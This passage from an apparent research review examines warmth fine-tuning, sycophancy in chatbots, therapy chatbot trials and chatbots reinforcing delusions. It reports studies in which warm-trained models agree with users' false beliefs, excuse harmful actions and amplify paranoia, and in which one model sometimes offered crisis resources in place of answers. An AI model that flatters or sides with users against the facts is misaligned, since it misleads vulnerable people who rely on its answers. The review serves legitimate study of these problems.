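- MedQA contains medical exam questions. The researchers reworded them so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative, such as "my brother, a 15-year-old".

They used 500 questions from each set except the disinformation one, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

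### How many more answers were wrong

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation set and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between models and question sets.

Some of the wrong answers were friendly evasions. In the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the original model, asked about Hitler's supposed escape to Argentina, answers that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model begins "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and treats the escape as a real possibility. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a more worrying medical example. The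 claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model asked about it might reply that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

The researchers next added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. They didn't test fear, which is common among people who write to a chatbot in a crisis.

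In another version, the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. The table shows these gaps as numbers of answers.

| What the user writes | Extra wrong answers from the warm model per 1,000 questions |
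|---|---|
| The question alone | 74 |
| The question and a sentence expressing sadness | 119 |
| The question and a false belief | 110 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 121 |

Suppose an original model gets 150 of 1,000 plain questions wrong. Its warm version would get about 224 wrong. A user who asked one question would probably not notice the difference, but someone who asked a dozen medical questions in a bad week would probably get about one more wrong answer than with the original model.

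Agreement with the user explains only part of the loss of accuracy, because warmth training apparently also led to more errors when the user had stated no belief. About 70 of the 110 extra errors in the false-belief row would have occurred even without a stated belief, so only about 40 seem to come from the warm model agreeing with false beliefs more often. Errors rose most on the medical questions, which don't hint at a wrong answer.

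The study's press release and abstract give larger figures. In the release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and according to the abstract, errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. These figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model, question set and user message, since the average rise for plain questions is below 10 points.

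### Ruling out other causes

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further tests.

The researchers first checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

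Reply length didn't explain the effect either. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The third test was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers retrained Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is the best evidence that the warm style caused the extra errors, rather than retraining itself. But the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in ways other than warmth.

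Finally, the researchers instructed the same three models to be warm, without training them for it. Accuracy tended to fall again, but by less and not as consistently. It fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for the larger Llama.

The study lacked a useful comparison with a model retrained on the same conversations with the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in a partial replication, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and retrained three models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1). One copy of each model was trained on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

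Accuracy fell by 6.3 points in the copies trained on the original replies and by 5.9 points in those trained on the warm ones. These are averages over the three models and the three factual test sets that the two studies share (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA). Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the drop comes from the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual questions used in testing.

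This result weakens the case against warmth in small models, but it doesn't overturn the cold fine-tuning result. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that comparison only on larger models, with about a tenth of the data. Both findings could be true if ordinary retraining makes a small model less accurate, while a larger one loses accuracy mainly when the new replies are warm. Nobody has yet run the missing comparison on the larger models.

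The replication also provides little evidence on whether warmth training increases sycophancy. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions about philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user had already expressed an opinion. The three models chose the user's side 94 to 96% of the time before any retraining, which left little room for warmth training to raise the rate.

The evidence on emotional messages is mixed as well. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions and compared two original models with versions trained for warmth. On the same three factual sets, the emotional sentences lowered the warm versions' accuracy by only about one point more than the originals'. But these warm versions came from a different training set, which had made them only slightly warmer, so this isn't a close test of the 11.9-point gap. The largest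 drop was in the original Llama, whose accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems fell from 43% to 29% when the user sounded emotional, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer.

Shi and colleagues also found that the warmth score matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, less often than guessing would. This is a good reason not to rely on the score alone, but it doesn't invalidate Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because empathy is only one part of warmth and they had human ratings to support their scores.

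### Why this isn't a case for cold chatbots

One might conclude from the *Nature* study that chatbots for people in distress should be cold. Training for warmth causes errors, and more of them when the user is sad, while training for coldness causes few or none. A wrong answer can seriously harm someone in distress.

The study measured only whether answers were correct. It had no distressed users. Ibrahim and colleagues added expressions of sadness to quiz questions, and nobody received the answers or acted on them. The researchers deliberately chose questions with clear answers, but many questions that distressed people ask have none. The results therefore can't show whether a warm reply leaves people better or worse off than a cold one.

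The experiment gives little support for making models colder, even as a way to improve accuracy. The cold versions of Qwen-32B and GPT-4o were about as accurate as the original models. The results are a reason to be careful about adding warmth in this way, but not to remove the warmth a model already has.

An accurate answer helps only if the person reads it. In the experiments with chatbot users, more people found the embassy with the friendly chatbot, and dropouts were most common during the weeks with the unempathetic activity coach. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question. A cold chatbot would answer 900 correctly and a warm one 826. If 15% of people leave before reading the cold chatbot's answer and 5% before reading the warm one's (both rates are invented), 785 people read a correct answer from the warm chatbot and 765 from the cold one. But 165 people read a wrong answer from the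 warm chatbot, compared with 85 from the cold one. The better choice depends on the question. A wrong answer may be far worse than none after an overdose, but the warmer chatbot could well be the better choice for someone who can't sleep.

The study also can't separate the effects of kindness and agreement, because the warm rewrites may have contained both. The instruction behind the rewrites, which Shi and colleagues reprint, was to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings, and offer reassurance and gentle comfort. Close friends often let a doubtful claim pass. Chi and colleagues' friend prompt, unlike their therapist prompt, made even a much newer model more likely to endorse the user's account. A model trained on thousands of friend-like replies may learn the same habit, even if each rewrite keeps the original facts.

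Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, and that a model trained on that writing may reproduce the conflict. They propose training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They also report early signs that warm models side with users too readily when giving personal advice. The effects of such advice on people are a separate question from the models' error rate.

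### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, with a fairly large average effect of 0.757 standard deviations. However, models were often less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

The wording of a request for warmth also matters. Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B several instructions without retraining it, and used GPT-4o to score the empathy of its replies to counselling questions.

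| Instruction to the model | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, with no emotional language | 74.3% | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Be deeply compassionate in every reply | 67.7% | 51.6% | 4.69 |
| Write like the user's closest friend (the instruction from the *Nature* study) | 57.9% | 42.6% | 4.67 |
| Be warm about emotional topics and direct about facts | 79.5% | 61.8% | 3.64 |
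| Put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate | 79.9% | 58.6% | 3.78 |

The compassionate and closest-friend instructions led to almost equally empathetic replies, but the friend instruction lowered scores by about 10 more points on TruthfulQA and 9 more on MedQA. The amount of warmth can't explain that difference. The friend instruction is much longer and more detailed, so it isn't clear which part of it caused the larger drop, but the result fits the idea that a model told to act as a friend takes on other behaviors besides kindness.

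The two instructions that protected accuracy made the model only slightly more empathetic than the plain one. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm only about emotional topics made its replies to counselling questions less empathetic than not telling it to be warm. Pulipaka and colleagues got better results with newer models when they asked for firmness and acknowledgement together, but they measured whether the models gave way to users, not whether their answers were accurate.

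Training on more suitable examples is another option. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o write a warm answer for each. The three retrained models lost less than one point on average across the three factual sets. But on the counselling questions, two of them became only slightly more empathetic and the third became less empathetic, which may partly explain the small loss. Training on questions similar to those in the test may also have hidden a loss of accuracy.

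These warm-trained models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure. The test checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise says is true when, for example, a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the training answers were warm only for emotional topics, and direct, firm or professional for others, Llama's score fell by 8 points and DeepSeek's by 6, while Qwen's rose by 20. Matching the tone to the subject looks more promising than using the same warmth everywhere, at least in small models.

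Rewarding empathy directly produced a similar trade-off. In a single training run, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathetic replies. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores for general knowledge and for honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points. Its medical knowledge and its resistance to common misconceptions did not get worse.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote both sides of the training conversations, making the users sceptical and difficult and the replies warm and calming. In ordinary training data, warm replies usually go to pleasant users and comply with their requests, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. All four of the small models they trained became warmer, and they complied with harmful requests less often than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites.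 When the researchers rewrote only the users, the gain in warmth mostly disappeared.

The method modestly lowered scores on a test of broad knowledge, by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang didn't test whether the models corrected users' false beliefs. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a warm reply can include before going on to help, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, training on kind and steady answers to difficult users is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues propose, and a similar training set could include users who are sad and mistaken.

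Researchers can also try to separate warmth from sycophancy inside the model. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in which those numbers shift when a reply is sycophantic, and the direction in which they shift when it is warm. Moving the numbers along either direction strengthens or weakens that quality without retraining the model. But the two directions partly overlap, so removing sycophancy also removes some warmth.

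The researchers tested Llama 2, a small model from 2023, which scored 85 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth before any changes. Reducing sycophancy and adding warmth in the usual way brought sycophancy down to 51.5, but warmth also fell to 30. When the researchers treated the two directions as independent axes, sycophancy again fell to 51.5 and warmth fell to 43, a loss of almost a third. Adding warmth alone raised the warmth score to 66 and left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, but sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

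## When a chatbot disputes the user's account of events

The tests of warm-trained models mostly used questions with known answers. People in distress often bring a chatbot questions without one, such as who was to blame for a quarrel or what a break-up implies about them. The chatbot can accept the user's version of events or challenge it. Trials of confrontational counselling varied the counsellor's manner along with whether they challenged the client, but some recent chatbot experiments vary the two separately.

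### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 language models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They used three sets of messages:

- The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the researchers put the models' average rate 48% higher.
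- The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. In all 2,000, readers had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved 47% of the time.

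Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the forum's baseline was zero and a percentage increase on zero is meaningless. If so, the models approved of about 87% of the actions in the ordinary requests for advice. But these rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so most of its replies took no explicit side.

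Approval can be hard to spot when a chatbot doesn't state it outright. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asks whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model calls the behaviour unconventional and attributes it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The reply excuses the deception in detached, even academic, language.

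Some of the models are now old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which included GPT-5.2, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the comparison between chatbots and people. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter one another too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic.

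In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team agreed that no single comparison is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, sometimes all at once. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. The results also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers. It is still unknown whether close friends would side with a user more or less often than strangers. But a friend's flattery can also mislead someone, so how approval affects the person who receives it matters more.

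### Disagreement in a friendly or neutral tone

Cheng and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. All participants then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

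The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a friendly or neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
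| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already knew far more about their own conflict than the chatbot did. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the chatbot's disapproval, compared with 50% after its approval.

The first experiment separated challenge from tone by using two styles for every reply, one neutral and machine-like, the other warm and informal. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An approving reply had the same effect in either style, so making a sycophantic chatbot colder probably wouldn't help. A disapproving reply kept its effect when it sounded friendly. A friendly style raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity more when the reply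 disapproved than when it approved, although this result was only just significant.

These findings support kind disagreement, but they don't show that blunt disagreement is harmless. The cooler style was neutral rather than harsh, the dispute was imaginary, and the researchers didn't recruit people in distress. They also measured opinions and intentions, not whether anyone felt hurt.

Participants rated approving replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted them more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with a similar question. They also rated replies presented as human more highly than the same replies presented as AI, but the replies presented as human did not influence their judgement any more.

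Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with an approving chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some of these banners also described the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed how people viewed the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

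### Whether agreement or disagreement made the difference

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether approval made people more confident that they were right, disapproval made them less confident, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), some of whom also carried out the warmth-training study, added a neutral group in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used three versions of GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone. One agreed with users, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

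In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. In another experiment, people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with the agreeing version were more certain of their views than those with the challenging version, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one.

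Both results suggest that much of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from disapproval making people doubt themselves, but they don't settle the matter because the two teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took a "neutral" reply as approval. If Ibrahim's participants did the same, comparing agreement with neutrality would understate the effect of agreement.

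A chatbot's disapproval can sway people even when it is unwarranted. In the live chats, the researchers set the chatbot to disapprove of the participant's actions without knowing who had been at fault, and some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. On average, participants who received disapproval came away less sure that they were right and more willing to apologise than those who received approval. That is a good outcome for someone who behaved badly, but not for someone who was wronged.

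Regularly challenging users in a pleasant tone doesn't seem to drive them away. In the three-week experiment, about 84% of chatbot users completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. Emotional well-being didn't differ significantly between the agreeing version and the other two. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, which someone using a chatbot at home doesn't get.

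They also preferred the agreeing version, and felt better and more understood after talking to it. When 500 other people tried all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Asking for a friend or a therapist

In these experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Chi and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.6 only a role. The friend role increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while the therapist role had the opposite effect.

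Across all 8,930 replies, reframing was more common than endorsement. The researchers counted three kinds of reframing: offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction, and gently pushing back on their moral view of the situation. Each appeared in 68 to 85% of replies, while each of the three endorsing behaviours appeared in 19 to 40%. These rates can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used different messages and counted only clear approval or disapproval, but they show that a recent model often challenges people without being told to.

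The friend's replies were more likely than the therapist's to agree with the user's explanation of events, by 13 percentage points, and with the user's moral view of other people, by 7 points. They were no more likely to intensify the user's emotions, so a reply might confirm a user's worst view of a relative without sounding heated. Asking a chatbot to reply as a friend may bring more agreement but no more comfort. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the two sets of replies no longer differed reliably in how soothing they were, but the friend's still scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on endorsement.

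The model also agreed more with people who were venting than with people who asked for advice. Replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on endorsement, and most of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for topic, length and negative emotion. People used more all-or-nothing language when venting, so the model may have agreed more readily with the very accounts it had most reason to question.

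Endorsement isn't always a mistake. Chi and colleagues point out that someone who has been treated unfairly may benefit from being told so. They scored whether replies agreed with the user, not whether agreement was warranted, and they didn't measure how the replies affected anyone.

### Chatbots that question painful beliefs

Trials with distressed people come closer to showing whether challenge helps. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a break-up either to one session with a chatbot called *overit* or to questionnaires alone. The session typically took about 20 minutes and had four phases:

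1. The chatbot asked what had happened and how the person felt.
2. It looked for a limiting belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and explored the evidence for and against it.
3. It asked "what if" questions and suggested other explanations for events.
4. It helped the person put into words what they had learned.

The second and third phases use the standard technique of cognitive therapy. The developers expected that a model told to both validate and challenge would mostly validate, so they gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions for only one phase at a time. A second call to the same model checked its progress, and the conversation couldn't leave the second phase until the chatbot had identified a belief to work on.

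Both groups started with scores of about 35 to 36 on a 16-item questionnaire about break-up distress. After a week, scores had fallen by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, the average falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The control group had largely caught up, so the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how far people eventually recovered.

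About a third of participants didn't complete the one-week questionnaire. The average break-up was almost 18 months old, so the trial provides little evidence about the first weeks after a break-up. Some participants were uncomfortable with how directly the chatbot challenged them, while others valued it. On the whole, they rated the chatbot highly for empathy, which suggests that people can find a chatbot supportive even while it questions their beliefs.

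One participant concluded that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship" and that someone they trusted had failed them. Another concluded that they had been sabotaging themselves. Either conclusion could be wrong, because the chatbot never heard from the former partners. The trial measured whether people felt less distressed, not whether their new beliefs were more accurate.

Therabot is the best-known chatbot in this area to draw on cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), its developers based its training data on best practice in psychotherapy, including this therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list. For four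 weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and they could keep using it for another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Menzel and colleagues put the fall in depression at 39% over four weeks, so the larger figure may include the follow-up period. All these percentages describe changes within the chatbot group, some of which would probably have happened without the chatbot. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

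The broader evidence is similar. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found consistent short-term reductions in depressive symptoms but mixed results for anxiety.

### What a no-treatment group cannot show

As in the trials of whole therapies, challenge was only one part of *overit*. People in the chatbot group told their story, received sympathetic attention, spent 20 minutes thinking about the break-up, saw a personal "recovery score" and had their beliefs questioned, while the control group did none of these things.

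After a week, the chatbot group had improved by about 5.5 points more than the control group, but this result doesn't separate the effect of being listened to from the effect of being challenged. The difference would have been the same if being listened to had lowered distress by 8 points and being challenged had raised it by 2.5, or if the challenge had accounted for the whole benefit.

People who reported a sudden insight after the session improved more, and Menzel and colleagues estimate that insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. But someone can reach an insight just by telling the story aloud, and people who already feel better may be more willing to report one.

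A trial that compares a therapy chatbot only with no treatment can make the therapy look effective even if an ordinary chatbot would do about as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Compared with no treatment, the therapy chatbot lowered scores on one depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure.

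That therapy was solution-focused, meaning it concentrated on finding small steps forward rather than examining beliefs. The trial therefore didn't test the effect of challenging users, and its groups were small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference. But it shows how much of a therapy chatbot's apparent benefit an ordinary conversation might provide.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either a chatbot app or a digital workbook with the same therapy exercises. The trial therefore tested the value of conversation rather than of challenging users. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. Some of the researchers worked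 for Limbic, the company that makes the app.

Showing that a chatbot works better than another treatment wouldn't settle the question either. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports less anxiety among students after 12 weeks with a chatbot than after face-to-face group therapy. The two treatments differ in too many ways to credit the result to any one difference.

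A better test would give two groups the same chatbot in the same tone, but in one group the chatbot would listen more instead of questioning people's beliefs. Menzel and colleagues propose a similar comparison. The test should also record whether anyone got worse, because an average improvement can hide a few people whom the questioning hurt.

### Challenging someone after hearing one side

A user's account of a conflict usually mixes what happened with what the user thinks it means. "My brother didn't come to the funeral" describes an event, while "he never cared about Mum" is a conclusion. The chatbot has only the user's account, so it rarely has grounds to dispute the event, but it can often point out that the conclusion doesn't follow. Delusions are the main exception, because the events themselves may not have happened.

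A man whose wife died of a heart attack while he slept beside her writes, "If I'd woken up, she'd be alive. I killed her." A deferential chatbot would not dispute that belief. A good challenge might be, "I'm so sorry. You were asleep and didn't know she was in danger. That isn't the same as killing her." The chatbot can say this firmly because it follows from what he has written, but it has no basis for saying that she would have died anyway.

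The timing of a challenge also matters. *overit* asked people for their story before it questioned their beliefs. If a chatbot opens by arguing with a grieving man, he may feel that it is correcting his grief.

Disputing self-blame is an unusual kind of challenge because the user often wants to be contradicted. Cheng and colleagues point out that "You did what's right for you" can be sycophantic even when it contradicts a user who has just admitted doing something wrong. A chatbot therefore can't avoid sycophancy just by disagreeing. If the man had dismissed his wife's chest pain that evening and told her not to make a fuss, "you did nothing wrong" would be false comfort, and he would probably know it. The chatbot could accept that he made a terrible mistake and still dispute that he killed her. It may need to ask what happened to know which reply fits.

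Hearing only one side is less of a problem when users describe their own bad behaviour. People tend to tell a story to their own advantage unless they are inclined to blame themselves, so conduct that sounds bad in their version is unlikely to sound better in the other person's. The user who pretended to be unemployed has already admitted the deception, so the chatbot doesn't need to hear from the girlfriend before saying, "I can see why you wanted to be sure of her. But you misled her for two years, and she deserves to hear that from you."

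This reply acknowledges the user's motive but disputes the excuse, and it criticises what they did without calling them manipulative. The chatbot should also check whether the girlfriend wants to hear from the user. If she has asked for no contact, an apology could be another imposition.

Asking a user to consider the other person's perspective could harm a victim of abuse. Suppose a woman writes, "He only hits me when I go on about money. Is it my fault?" A chatbot trying to be even-handed might ask her to consider the stress he is under, or suggest a calmer way to bring up money. That could be good advice in an ordinary quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, and they treat this as a possible reason sycophancy does harm. But in this case, his perspective would support her belief that she causes the violence.

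Their measure of willingness to repair a relationship would also be misleading in her case. It rises when someone wants to apologise or change their own behaviour, and she may have been doing both for years. A chatbot that pushed her to do more of either would score well on the measure while making her situation worse.

A better reply is: "No. It isn't your fault that he hits you, whatever you said about money. Are you safe right now?" This accepts her account of what happened and challenges the conclusion that she is to blame. The chatbot doesn't need his account first, because no argument about money would make the violence her fault. The chatbot has much less basis for saying what kind of man he is, whether he will change, or whether it would be safe for her to leave tonight.

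A chatbot can't verify a user's account of abuse, and a person who hits their partner may also write as the victim. A man who writes "She pushed me until I lost it" is seeking the same comfort as someone who was hit. A chatbot that always sided with the user would excuse his violence, but one that judged the act would tell him that being provoked doesn't make hitting her acceptable.

Wrongly doubting the woman can also do much more harm than wrongly believing her. If she has exaggerated, a reply that says the violence isn't her fault and asks whether she is safe does little harm. If she is telling the truth and the chatbot doubts her, she may conclude that nobody will believe her and decide not to tell anyone else.

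## Delusion and mania

A chatbot can answer a grieving man's self-blame by pointing to facts he already accepts. This rarely works with a delusion, which persists despite contrary evidence. Delusions are one symptom of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality and may also hear voices or speak in a disorganised way. They can also occur in mania, a period of unusually high mood and energy in which people sleep little, feel exceptionally able and often take risks.

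Delusion and mania are the hardest case for tone because agreement can strengthen the belief, while flat contradiction can end the conversation or even become part of the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated conversation in which a cybersecurity consultant comes to believe that Claude Haiku 4.5 is conscious. The model denies this and calls the user's reliance on it and neglect of sleep and food a warning sign. The user takes this directness as further proof, reasoning that no machine would have shown such specific care.

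Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people develop delusions while using a chatbot. Some of these cases have led to lawsuits. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the term isn't a recognised diagnosis. Researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause the delusions.

Clear cases seem to be rare. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, and 61% of these were in their first episode. The chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and rarely set off new ones. The true number is probably higher, since medical records mention chatbots only if someone brings them up. Of the 28 cases, 24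 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then.

### What clinicians advise, and how good the evidence is

Clinical guidance recommends showing empathy without endorsing the delusion, and turning the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. In a qualitative study by Zangrilli and colleagues (2014), cited by Aquilina and colleagues, psychiatrists in acute care asked patients what they believed and how it affected them, but questioned the belief itself only cautiously. They worried that a challenge would make patients defensive or damage the therapeutic alliance.

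Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, offered similar advice in Psychiatric News. She said that people in early psychosis are looking for explanations of strange new experiences, and that validating those experiences may help them turn to clinicians and family instead of AI.

The evidence for this guidance is fairly weak. A study of how psychiatrists talk to patients can describe good practice, but it can't show that patients recover faster because of it. Aquilina and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of alliance and outcome in the treatment of schizophrenia, but like other research on the alliance, it leaves open whether a stronger alliance improves outcomes. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis also distinguishes validating patients' emotions from endorsing their beliefs, but trials of the whole therapy can't isolate the effect of one way of speaking.

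The warning against contradiction has some support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that contradicting delusions is often ineffective and cites an article on how therapists can reduce reactance in patients with delusions. Confrontation provoked similar resistance in problem drinkers. Non-collusive empathy is therefore a reasonable clinical consensus, but nobody seems to have tested it as a separate component.

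### How a user and a chatbot can strengthen a belief together

The best-known account of how agreement does harm comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They propose a loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification:

1. The user mentions a suspicion, such as that colleagues are plotting against them.
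2. The chatbot, which developers have trained partly on people's approval, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more convinced.
4. The user's next message expresses the belief more strongly, and the chatbot adapts its reply to that message.

How certain the chatbot sounds matters in the third step. When people talk to each other, how sure someone sounds helps others judge how much weight to give their opinion. A chatbot sounds fluent and confident whether or not it is right, so when it repeats a user's own idea, the user may mistake it for an independent second opinion. People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Many are also isolated, so they have fewer people to check those beliefs with.

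Dohnány and colleagues simulated more than 300 conversations to test whether a chatbot and a user can increase each other's paranoia. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. This shows that the model adapts to paranoid language, but not how a person's beliefs would change, because the user was also a language model.

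The loop may not require poor reasoning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly in line with the evidence. In the model, even this user can become confident in a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

### What 19 users' chat logs show

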